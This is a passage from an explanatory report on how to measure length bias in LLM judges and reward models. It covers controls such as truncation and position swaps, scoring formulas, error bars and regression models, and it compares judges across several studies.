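None of these averages differs significantly from 3, but a small or noisy study can miss a real difference in quality. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than 0.30 points on all four dimensions. They had set that margin in advance.

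This check is better than most, but it leaves room for doubt about the main result. Llama-3.1-8B's scores for shortened answers fell by 0.60 points (0.39 to 0.82 on individual question sets), about 7% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale. The test's margin of 0.30 is about 8% of the range of a 1-to-5 scale. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the test would allow a loss of quality roughly as large as the fall in scores, even though it is meant to rule out lost quality as the explanation for that fall.

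The measured averages are well within the allowed margin around 3, but they combine lengthened and shortened answers. If half the pairs were shortened and the lengthened ones averaged exactly 3 for overall quality, the shortened ones would average 2.88.

The rewriting itself could also explain why shortening moved the scores so much more than lengthening did. Suppose that any rewrite by the editing model lowered an answer's score by 0.22 points, and that the change in length added 0.38 points to lengthened answers and took 0.38 from shortened ones. Lengthened answers would then gain 0.16 points and shortened ones would lose 0.60, as observed. The results don't show that this happened. Same-length paraphrases or double rewrites would help distinguish the two explanations.

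Xu and colleagues used people to check that their edits were neutral, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues used them to set the target verdict. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions that users had put to chatbots, had GPT-4o answer them, and used RATE's double rewrite to make a longer and a shorter version of each answer. Three people compared each pair, choosing one version or a tie, and the majority choice became the target. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated the share of pairs in which the model preferred the longer version (its skew) and the share in which it disagreed with the human majority (its miscalibration).

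Bharadwaj and colleagues found that four reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while the human majority preferred it in only 33.7%. If they had assumed that the versions were equally good, and so expected a rate of 50%, they would have measured a bias of about 10 points instead of 26. They also tested three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Of the five features they studied, length and vagueness produced the largest gaps between these judges and people.

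The human verdicts on individual pairs were not very reliable. After dropping ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues had 89 length pairs left, with a weighted agreement rate of 71.9%. That rate implies that the three readers were unanimous on only 14 pairs. If each reader had chosen at random among the longer version, the shorter version and a tie, about 13 of 89 such pairs would have been unanimous.

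Overall, the readers still preferred the shorter version in 59 of the 89 pairs, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison of overall rates is therefore more trustworthy than the miscalibration figure, which counts the model as wrong even when it disagrees with only a weak majority of readers. The readers also earned a flat dollar per submission, which may have given some of them a reason to favor whichever version was quicker to read.

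### Why the judge must also notice missing content

Even if every lengthened version is neutral, a judge can pass the test by giving the same verdict whatever the answers contain. A judge that always returns "tie" never prefers the longer version, so it passes every padding test that counts such preferences as failures. A pointwise judge that gives every answer a 7 passes for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues express the problem as a pair of requirements. A judge must hold still when an edit preserves what it is supposed to judge, and it must move when an edit changes it. They measure the two separately:

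invariance = P( same verdict, given an edit that should not matter )

sensitivity = P( different verdict, given an edit that should matter )

P stands for probability. A judge that never changes its verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two numbers would give each judge 0.5, the same as a judge with moderate scores on both. Chen and colleagues therefore always report the two numbers together.

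A low measured length bias is evidence only that a judge's verdicts don't change with length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a length bias below 0.011 for all of them, but a judge that always gave the same verdict would have scored zero. The study has separate evidence that some of its judges can tell good answers from bad. On JudgeBench, where each pair has one objectively correct answer, the judge Kimi K2.5 had an agreement score of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But JudgeBench uses different answers from the length test, and the score doesn't show how the judge would react if part of an answer were removed.

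Truncation controls test this directly, which is why Soumik ran them alongside expansions. They also require more than a change of verdict, because the judge has to prefer the complete answer. Here is how four imaginary judges would respond to three kinds of pair:

| Judge | Restatement | Neutral expansion | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "tie" | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Always picks the longer version | Longer | Longer | Longer |
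| Always picks the shorter version | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
| Compares the content | Shorter | Tie | Longer |

Each of the first three judges gives the target verdict for one kind of pair and fails the other two. Only the judge that compares the content gets all three right. An experiment that includes only one kind of pair will therefore give a perfect score to one of the judges that ignore content.

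RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, tried to avoid favoring long answers by keeping the correct answers no longer than the incorrect ones. But Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs, so a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would beat chance.

Truncation controls also need to vary in difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on small edits that made a scientific claim broader or more confident. They asked for graded scores rather than verdicts, and chose how large a score difference counted as a change so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was 0.319, ranging from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The length edits had failed the human check, so the invariance figures come from changes of format, tone and word order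 and don't measure length bias.

The sensitivity figures are relevant to truncation because some of the edits deleted words. The judges detected the change 38% of the time when an edit removed a condition, such as "at low temperatures" from a claim that a coating resists rust, and 21% of the time when it removed a hedge such as "may". A judge that detects when half an answer is missing may therefore still fail to detect a small but important deletion.

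Good controls would include both small and large cuts. In the flower answer, deleting "every two days" from the second tip removes only three words and leaves a complete sentence, but the reader no longer knows how often to change the water.

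## How is the size of the effect calculated?

Suppose a judge compares 50 answers with longer versions that add no information. It picks the longer version in 31 pairs and the shorter version in 12, and it declares 7 ties. The judge prefers the longer version in 62% of all pairs, or in 72% if ties are excluded. Subtracting the shorter version's share of all pairs from the longer version's share gives +0.38. Readers therefore need to know which measure an experiment used to interpret its figure for length bias.

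### Counting wins and ties

The failure rate, which Zheng and colleagues used in their repetitive-list experiment, is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer version:

failure rate = longer wins / pairs = 31 / 50 = 62%

Ties and wins for the shorter version both count as passes. Two other judges could also pick the longer version 31 times, with one declaring a tie in the remaining 19 pairs and the other picking the shorter version in all 19. Both would have a failure rate of 62%, even though the second is much closer to an even split. Dropping the ties doesn't solve the problem, since it raises the original judge's figure to 72% (31 of 43) and the first hypothetical judge's to 100%.

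The signed bias score, which Soumik uses, subtracts the wins for the shorter version:

signed bias score = (longer wins − shorter wins) / pairs = (31 − 12) / 50 = +0.38

The score runs from −1 (the shorter version always wins) to +1 (the longer version always wins). The two imaginary judges now get different scores, +0.62 and +0.24. But a score of zero can come from 50 ties or from 25 wins for each version, so a study should also publish the number of wins for each version and the number of ties.

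The meaning of a score also depends on the target verdict. An unbiased judge scores about zero on neutral expansions but −1 on restatements, so even a score of zero on restatements is a sign of length bias.

### How precise is a score from 50 pairs?

Another 50 answers would have given a somewhat different score. To estimate how different, give each pair +1 if the longer version wins, −1 if the shorter one wins and 0 for a tie. The signed bias score is the average of these numbers, so the usual standard error of an average applies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it with every evaluation result. Here it is:

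standard error = √[ (0.62 + 0.24 − 0.38²) / 50 ] ≈ 0.12

The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.15 to 0.61. The judge almost certainly favors the longer versions, but the data don't show whether the bias is mild or severe.

The formula is unreliable when the results are very lopsided. If the longer version won all 50 pairs, the standard error would be zero, as if the result were certain. An exact binomial interval for the win rate would run from 93% to 100%.

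An interval is even more important when the score is near zero. If the judge had declared the same 7 ties but split its other verdicts almost evenly, the interval would run from about −0.26 to +0.26, so the result would not show that the judge is unbiased.

An experimenter can also decide in advance how large a bias has to be to matter. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, set this threshold at 5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts. They report a bias if the whole interval lies above the threshold, report no bias if the whole interval lies below it, and label every other result unclear.

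### How many pairs does an experiment need?

The same formula gives the number of pairs needed to detect a bias of a given size. For a true score b, the calculation is:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (longer share + shorter share − b²) / b²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero if the bias is real. For a true score of 0.10 and a judge that never declares a tie, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.99 / 0.01, or nearly 800 pairs.

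Ties reduce the number of pairs needed because they make the results less variable. An experiment would need about 670 pairs for a judge that ties in 14% of them, like the one in the example, and about 380 for a judge that ties in half. By the same formula, 50 pairs with 14% ties can reliably detect only a score of about 0.34 or more, so an experiment that small will usually miss a weak bias.

### Counting changed verdicts

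Some experiments start with two different answers, lengthen one of them and check whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, did this as part of CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each of 500 math and science questions, and then padded the worse one. The results of such a test can be expressed in two equivalent ways:

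flip rate = changed verdicts / pairs

robustness rate = unchanged verdicts / pairs = 1 − flip rate

ChatGPT, for example, had a robustness rate of 0.900 in the length test, so its flip rate was 10%.

Neither measure shows whether verdicts moved towards the padded answer or away from it. If 10 of 100 verdicts change, all 10 may have moved towards the padded answer, or 5 may have moved towards it and 5 away. The net shift is the fraction of verdicts that moved towards the padded answer minus the fraction that moved away, which is +0.10 in the first case and zero in the second.

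The result also depends on which answer is padded. If the worse answer is padded, a judge that dislikes padding will keep choosing the better one and look perfectly robust. Its bias can change a verdict only if the better answer is padded, so Lukassen and colleagues, who repeated most of CALM's tests on newer judges, added a version of the length test that does this.

A judge will also have a higher flip rate on a set of closely matched answers than on a set with obvious winners. Some of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Across most of the bias tests, these models flipped 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

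A flip rate also leaves out changes too small to reverse a verdict. In four of the tests, none of them about length, the typical decision model changed its probability by more than 0.10 but kept the same verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. Such changes still matter if a developer uses the probability as a training reward.

### Separating bias from random variation

A judge may change its verdict even when nobody has edited anything, because most language models choose their words partly at random. Ye and colleagues measured this by sending the original prompt a second time. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one rate from the other:

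excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

ChatGPT's consistency rate on the math and science questions was 0.998, so its excess rate of changed verdicts in the length test was 0.098. The padding caused nearly all the changed verdicts.

The correction can also remove an apparent bias entirely. In another of CALM's tests, Ye and colleagues replaced the labels on the answers with the names of well-known models. GPT-4-Turbo changed about 14% of its verdicts when the names were added (a robustness rate of 0.858), and about the same share when the prompt was repeated unchanged on that dataset (a consistency rate of 0.856).

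Ignoring this variation can reverse a comparison between judges. The typical decision model looked less biased than the typical 2026 language model judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by robustness rate, but in only three when measured by excess. The decision models had seemed robust largely because they almost never change a verdict at random. The excess slightly understates the edit's effect on an erratic judge, because a random change sometimes undoes one that the edit caused.

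Repeated runs also make a score more precise, up to a point. Miller works through a case in which scores are right or wrong and question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. However many times each question is asked, the variance can't fall by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few repeats, the experimenter gains more by adding new answers.

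Miller advises against setting the judge's temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. At zero, the judge always gives its most probable verdict. A judge that picks the longer version 55% of the time in every pair has a signed bias score of +0.10, but at a temperature of zero it would pick the longer version every time and score +1. When a judge reports probabilities, the experimenter can average them instead, which removes the random variation without exaggerating the preference.

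### Changes in score

In pointwise judging, the simplest measure is the mean score shift:

mean score shift = average of (score of longer version − score of original)

Xu and colleagues found a mean difference of +0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B. The standard error of this mean is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of answers.

Taking the difference between the scores of the longer and shorter versions of each answer removes most of the variation in quality between answers. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is about a third of what it would be if the longer and shorter versions came from unrelated answers.

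Random variation can still be large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a single pointwise score has a 95% margin of error of ±1.2 points on a ten-point scale. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a margin of about ±1.7, which is far too wide to detect a shift of 0.16. Averaging the difference over 400 answers would reduce the margin from this random variation to less than ±0.1.

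The mean change in score can hide opposite effects, such as a gain for short answers and an equal loss for long ones. It also gives every one-point change the same weight, and an answer that already has the top score can't gain points.

### Judging each pair in both orders

A judge's preference for the first or second answer can look like length bias. If the longer version always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer gets a signed bias score of +1. Randomizing the order makes this judge's expected score zero, but its score in a single experiment may still differ from zero by chance. A position swap, in which the judge sees each pair in both orders, makes its score exactly zero.

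When a judge sees each pair in both orders, the experimenter needs a rule for pairs where the two verdicts disagree. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. Suppose that in 100 pairs the longer version wins both times in 40, the shorter version wins both times in 20, and each wins once in the other 40. The signed bias score is (40 − 20) / 100, or +0.20. Dropping the 40 tied pairs would raise it to +0.33.

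Averaging the two verdicts also gives +0.20 here. The two rules give different results when the longer version wins in one order and ties in the other. Zheng and colleagues' rule counts that as a tie, while averaging counts it as half a win, which preserves some evidence of a weak preference.

Recording contradictory verdicts as ties makes sense when the judge has no stable preference. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct. When the verdict depended on the order of the answers, the judges' first verdicts were right only 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for other pairs. A figure near 50% is expected because one of two opposite verdicts must be right.

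Counting contradictory verdicts as ties can discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a set of pairs with one clearly better answer, Soumik found that this rule lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdicts from 73.4% to 62.3%. In a length experiment, the rule can also make length bias look smaller than it is. If a judge favors longer answers but favors whichever answer comes first even more, many of its verdicts will contradict each other when the order is swapped, and they will count as ties.

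The experimenter should also record which answer is longer, rather than rely on its label or its place in the prompt. In Soumik's 50 pairs, 16 of the expansions were shorter than the originals, so the first answer was the longer one in only 34. A judge that always picked the longer answer should score +1, but counting wins for the first answer would give it only (34 − 16) / 50, or +0.36. Soumik had to correct earlier figures for this reason.

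Some replies contain no readable verdict. Lukassen and colleagues leave these out. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), in which judges decide which of two options a text supports, counts them as "none". Either choice is harmless when such replies are rare, as they were in both studies. If unreadable replies were more common for long answers, leaving them out could distort the result.

### Counting each original answer once

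Position swaps, repeated runs and several lengthened versions can produce many verdicts from a few answers. An experiment with 50 answers, three lengths, two orders and five runs produces 1,500 verdicts, but it still covers only 50 answers. If one answer happens to suit a wordy style, that affects all 30 of its verdicts.

Treating the verdicts as independent makes the result look too precise. In the opening example, suppose the judge evaluates each pair four times and gives the same verdict each time. The score is still +0.38, but a calculation based on 200 verdicts would shrink the interval from 0.15–0.61 to 0.26–0.50, even though the repeats add no information.

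The simplest remedy is to average all the verdicts for each original answer, then calculate the standard error from those 50 averages. Another is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between them. Each sample must be made up of whole answers, with all their verdicts kept together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. If an experiment includes several answers to each question, it is safer to group the verdicts by question.

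A third option is a clustered standard error, which accounts for related observations. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for such calculations, notes that most evaluation results still appear without error bars.

### Testing several lengths

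A score from one length ratio doesn't show how the bias grows. In a dose-response design, the experimenter makes several versions of each answer, for example at 1.5, 2 and 3 times the original length, and calculates a score for each. A paraphrase of the original length serves as a control. Here are invented signed bias scores for three judges:

| Length ratio | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
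| 1 (paraphrase) | 0.00 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 3 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

An experiment that only doubled the length would give all three judges the same score. The full curves show that A's preference grows with length, B favors rewritten text whatever its length, and C rewards moderate padding but penalizes heavy padding.

Published studies have only partly followed this design. *BabelJudge* has a severity setting that controls how many sentences it repeats. Ye and colleagues plotted the robustness rate against the length ratio and found that the rate fell as answers grew longer. Some judges had shifted away from the padded answers and others toward them, which a robustness rate alone cannot show. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that length began to influence one judge when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one.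 But that study grouped existing pairs by length ratio instead of editing them, so the pairs in each group may have differed in other ways.

Results from different studies are hard to compare partly because the studies lengthen answers by different amounts. Zheng and colleagues doubled only the numbered list in each answer, so the increase in total length depended on how much of the answer the list took up. Soumik's expansions averaged 2.8 times the length of the originals. The type of edit also differed, since Zheng and colleagues restated existing content while Soumik expanded it.

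Sometimes even the measures differ between studies. *Reliability without Validity* reports effects below 0.011, notes that these are far smaller than the effects in studies from 2023, and suggests that judges have become less sensitive to length. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because Wu and Aji, whom the paper cites for the older effects, reported Elo ratings, and a gap in Elo ratings has no direct equivalent on the paper's scale.

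### Estimating the effect with a regression

A regression can combine results from many lengths and judges. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a general framework for this, developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute. (The lead researcher is Magda Dubois, not the Yann Dubois of Length-Controlled AlpacaEval.) The framework models the verdicts of a grader, who can be a person or a model judge, as a function of the grader's identity and the answers' features, including their length.

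For pairwise judging, the model is:

log-odds(first system wins) = β₀ + β₁[pair of systems] + β₂[grader] + β₃[grader] × length difference

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The first term is a baseline, the second allows for one system being better than the other, and the third allows for a grader's general tendency to choose the first system listed. The length difference is the number of tokens in the first system's answer minus the number in the other's. Each grader has its own length coefficient, β₃, which is positive if the grader tends to choose longer answers.

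For example, a coefficient of 0.5 per 100 extra tokens multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.65. An answer with a 50% chance of winning would rise to 62%, but one with a 90% chance would rise only to 94%. The coefficient therefore can't be read directly as a change in win rate, and it can't be interpreted without its unit of length.

The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. It also assumes that the graders' coefficients come from a common distribution, which makes the estimate for a grader with few verdicts less erratic by pulling it towards the group average. To test for length bias, the researcher checks whether the model predicts verdicts better with the length term than without it, and then whether the range for β₃ excludes zero. The researcher can also define a range of negligible effects. *Skewed Score* mentions ±0.18 on the log-odds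 scale, which would move a 50% chance of winning by less than five percentage points.

For pointwise scores, the framework treats the points on the scale as ordered categories and estimates the distances between them. A step from 5 to 6 may then be larger than a step from 9 to 10, whereas the mean score shift counts every step as equal.

*Skewed Score* illustrates this method with simulated data, so it provides no evidence about real judges. In its length example, an imaginary researcher finds a positive coefficient and infers that the judge prefers longer answers "irrespective of their intrinsic quality". That inference would be too strong for real, unedited answers because the statistical model, like the one in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, has no term for how informative each answer is. Comparing the judge's coefficient with a human grader's helps, provided that the human isn't biased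 too.

The model also assumes that every extra token has the same effect on the log-odds. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval (Dubois et al.) instead uses a curve that flattens out. A length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as 0.96, so further length adds almost nothing. Neither model could fit Judge C, whose preference changes direction.

Regression is more convincing when the data come from an experiment. If each pair consists of an answer and its own rewrite, the systems no longer differ and the model can be much simpler:

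log-odds(rewrite wins) = α + β × log(length ratio)

The logarithm is zero at a ratio of 1, so α measures the appeal of rewritten text and β measures the effect of length. Judge B would have a positive α and a β near zero, and Judge A the reverse. Ties need an extra category, as in the model for scores. Like RATE, the model separates these effects only if rewriting has the same side effects at every length.

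## How much does the effect differ from one judge model to another?

Judge models differ in both the size and the direction of their length bias. Some pick the longer version of an answer far more often than the shorter one, and some have no clear preference. Several recent judges favor the original answer over a padded version. Studies use different edits and measures, so the safest comparisons are between judges tested on the same edited answers.

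### Five judges on the same 50 pairs

Soumik made such a comparison between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following, and wrote an expanded version of each answer. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five judges compared the two versions, using a minimal prompt that allowed ties. They also judged the 25 truncation pairs.

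| Judge | Signed bias score | 95% interval, if no ties | Complete answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.19 to 0.69 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.03 to 0.51 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.32 to 0.24 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.40 to 0.16 | 25 of 25 |

We calculated the intervals from the published scores, assuming that no pair ended in a tie. This assumption makes the intervals as wide as possible.

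Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favored the longer versions. The other three scores are compatible with no bias. Claude's score of −0.12 means that the shorter version won six more of the 50 pairs than the longer one, which would be distinguishable from zero only if Claude had declared ties in about four-fifths of the pairs. Gemini Flash would need ties in about a fifth of the pairs for its score to be distinguishable from zero. Soumik describes Claude as a judge that prefers concise answers, but 50 pairs are too few to show this preference.

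The gap between the two extremes, Llama and Claude, is more certain. It is 0.56, and even if their verdicts were unrelated, its interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.93. The judges also scored the same answers, so if some expansions were slightly more useful than the originals, all five scores would probably have gone up. That would explain a high score better than a difference between two judges. Soumik had people check a sample of the formatting pairs but not the length pairs, so the score that would indicate no bias is uncertain.

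In the truncation pairs, the judges recognized the more complete answer with accuracy between 0.88 and 1.00. A judge that only counted words would have scored 25 out of 25 on these pairs and +1 on the expansions, and none of the five judges did both. Llama's three errors don't show that it is worse than the others at spotting missing content, because 22 correct verdicts out of 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 97%. The complete answer also came first in every truncation pair, which would have helped any judge that favors the first position.

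### What went wrong with the expansions

Two flaws make these scores less trustworthy. First, 16 of the 50 expansions came out shorter than the originals. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length. But the shortened rewrites may have lost useful content, so a judge could have good reason to choose the longer original.

This could account for a large part of the positive scores. Llama's score of +0.44 means that the longer version won 22 more pairs than the shorter one. If the longer version won all 16 of the reversed pairs, it was ahead by only six in the other 34, a score of +0.18. The same calculation would reduce Gemini Pro's score to +0.12. These figures assume the worst case. Soumik has released the individual verdicts, so other researchers can score the 34 proper expansions separately.

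Soumik has corrected the other flaw, which was that an earlier version of the study counted wins for the first answer instead of the longer one. The list of main claims still contains the old conclusion, a "conciseness preference" and a negative bias across all models, but three of the five scores in the corrected table are positive.

Position can still distort the corrected scores. With the minimal prompt, each judge saw each pair in only one order, and the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore score +0.36 for length. Soumik found almost no position bias when the two answers were identical, but a judge can easily call identical answers a tie. Another prompt in the study gives better evidence because it showed every pair in both orders. Llama scored +0.56 with that prompt and Gemini Pro scored +0.32, so position doesn't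 explain why these two judges favored the longer versions.

### Older and newer judges

The length test in CALM, the set of bias tests by Ye and colleagues, provides a record of six judges from 2024, all of which saw the same 500 pairs with the worse answer padded. Their prompt told them to ignore length and did not offer a tie. The excess in the last column leaves out changes due to random variation:

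| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| GLM-4 | 0.887 | 0.970 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.915 | 0.990 | 0.075 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.952 | 0.999 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.021 |

With 500 questions, the sampling error is much smaller than in Soumik's test. Padding changed GPT-4o's verdicts least often, about a fifth as often as ChatGPT's or Qwen2's. The four judges at the top of the table are too close to rank with confidence.

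A high robustness rate does not prove that a judge is fair here, because only the worse answer was padded. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the better answer also always came first. A judge that strongly preferred the first position would therefore have looked both accurate and robust.

Lukassen and colleagues removed both problems when they repeated the test in October 2026. They shuffled the order and padded the better answer in a separate run. They also gave the same prompts to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, which makes this the cleanest comparison across generations. The newer judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. This is how many of them met the study's threshold for bias, at least five wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance:

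| Padded answer | Judges from 2024 | Judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The worse one | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| The better one | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five of the 2026 judges penalized them. If Lukassen and colleagues had padded only the worse answer, as the original test did, the newer judges would have appeared to have no length bias.

It is less clear that the newer judges are making a mistake. The padding prompt calls for sentences that are relevant but redundant, and a reader could reasonably mark an answer down for those. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the worse answer in each pair to be as correct and complete as the better one but less clear, so a judge should switch if padding makes the better answer harder to follow than the worse one. Five human evaluators had checked the padded worse answers for Ye and colleagues and judged 92.8% of them free of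 unintended biases, but Lukassen and colleagues did no such check on the padded better answers.

The five newer judges come from four developers and differ widely in price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost more than 20 times as much per verdict as Claude Haiku 5.5, yet both penalized padding. Such a widespread reaction is hard to attribute to one company's training or to model size, and it suggests that something changed between generations. Lukassen and colleagues could not identify the change because developers do not publish their training data and disclose only some of their models' sizes.

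Differences between the judges explain only part of why verdicts change. In a statistical model covering all of the study's bias tests, the individual prompt accounted for about 40% of the variation in which verdicts changed. The 2026 judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts as the typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. Two studies that use different answers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same judge.

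### Smaller and larger judges

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 judges on answers whose quality they controlled exactly. They built each answer from a set number of true and false statements and defined its quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Regardless of quality, they left some answers terse and padded others with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Each judge then compared every pair in a pool of 30 answers, in both orders.

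The result for each judge is a length coefficient on the log-odds scale, positive if the judge favored the elaborated answers. The number of pools is in brackets:

| Developer | Length coefficients |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini +0.98 (5), GPT-4.1 +0.38 (3), GPT-5.1 +0.14 (3) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite +1.32 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.22 (1) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-chat +1.00 (5), V4-flash +0.63 (3), V4-pro +0.44 (2) |
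| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 −0.50 (3), Sonnet 4.6 +0.46 (3), Opus 4.8 +0.05 (1) |
| Meta | Llama-3.1-8B +1.78 (10) |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B +1.45 (10) |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 +0.34 (10) |

The fifteenth judge, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, had a coefficient of −0.98 but could barely tell good answers from bad.

These coefficients are useful for comparing judges but not as absolute measures of bias. Each answer appeared at only one length, so when an elaborated answer won often, it is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone whether the judge favored its content or its elaboration. If the estimated quality of every elaborated answer were raised and the length coefficient lowered by the same amount, the statistical model would predict the same verdicts. The model separates the two effects by assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated. That is reasonable here because Xu, Zeng and colleagues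 assigned the elaboration independently, but the assumption still affects the size of the coefficients.

To remove the ambiguity, Xu, Zeng and colleagues also showed four open judges the same content in a terse and an elaborated version. The two versions must share one quality value, so the verdicts give direct evidence of the effect of elaboration. Adding more pairs to the original design could not do this, because even with 26 times as many comparisons, the data fitted every possible length coefficient equally well.

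Among the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models, the more capable judges had smaller coefficients. Xu, Zeng and colleagues likewise found that correcting for length helped the less competent judges most. But they measured competence by how many of the five best answers a judge identified before the correction, and length bias lowers that number by pushing worse answers into the judge's top five. Some of the link between competence and bias therefore comes from how they measured competence. They also acknowledge that a judge that had already identified all five could not improve.

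Model size alone doesn't explain the differences well. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 are both open models that the researchers could run on their own machines, and each judged ten pools. Their coefficients were +1.78 and +0.34. Claude Haiku is the smallest of the three Anthropic models and the only one that favored terse answers. In Soumik's test, Gemini Pro scored higher than the smaller Gemini Flash, although the difference could be due to chance. Results for the largest models are especially uncertain because Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged only one pool each.

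The result also depends on the type of edit. In a separate probe with pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time but penalized answers that contained obvious filler. (GPT-4o-mini also had the highest score of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, though it was only 0.010 on that study's scale.) The same judge can therefore appear biased towards length in one experiment and against it in another. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a positive coefficient here while its successor, Sonnet 5.5, penalized redundant padding in the CALM test. Because both the models and the edits differ, these two results don't show that the bias in Anthropic's models reversed between versions.

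*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and MiniMax judges from releases M2 to M2.7. The researchers added a fixed, innocuous string of padding to answers from the 419 LLMBar pairs. The reported bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

The paper does not define this measure, and the definition could reverse the conclusion. If 0.547 is a flip rate, the string changed more than half of the small judge's verdicts. If it is the share of pairs in which the padded answer won, and the string was added equally often to the better and the worse answer, then 0.5 would be neutral, the small judge would be almost unbiased, and the MiniMax models would be strongly biased against padding. Yang and colleagues treat a lower number as less bias, so the measure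 is more likely to be something like a flip rate, but they don't say which answer received the string.

Even a true flip rate of 0.547 would not necessarily show that Qwen3-1.7B favors longer answers. It chose the better LLMBar answer only 46.3% of the time, no better than guessing, and it changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A judge this poor at telling which answer is better may change its verdict after almost any edit. Random variation is a less likely cause, because the Qwen3 judges made nearly the same errors in repeated runs.

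The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because the MiniMax models come from another developer and differ in many other ways. The four Qwen3 models would provide a better test, but Yang and colleagues give no padding results for the three larger ones.

### Does the developer matter?

Anthropic's models have had mixed results on tests of length bias, which suggests that the bias is not a stable trait of a model family. Claude-v1 did as badly as GPT-3.5 on the repetitive-list test in 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was later the second most robust judge in Ye and colleagues' test, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest bias score in Soumik's. But in the comparison of 15 judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored elaborated answers more than GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1 did.

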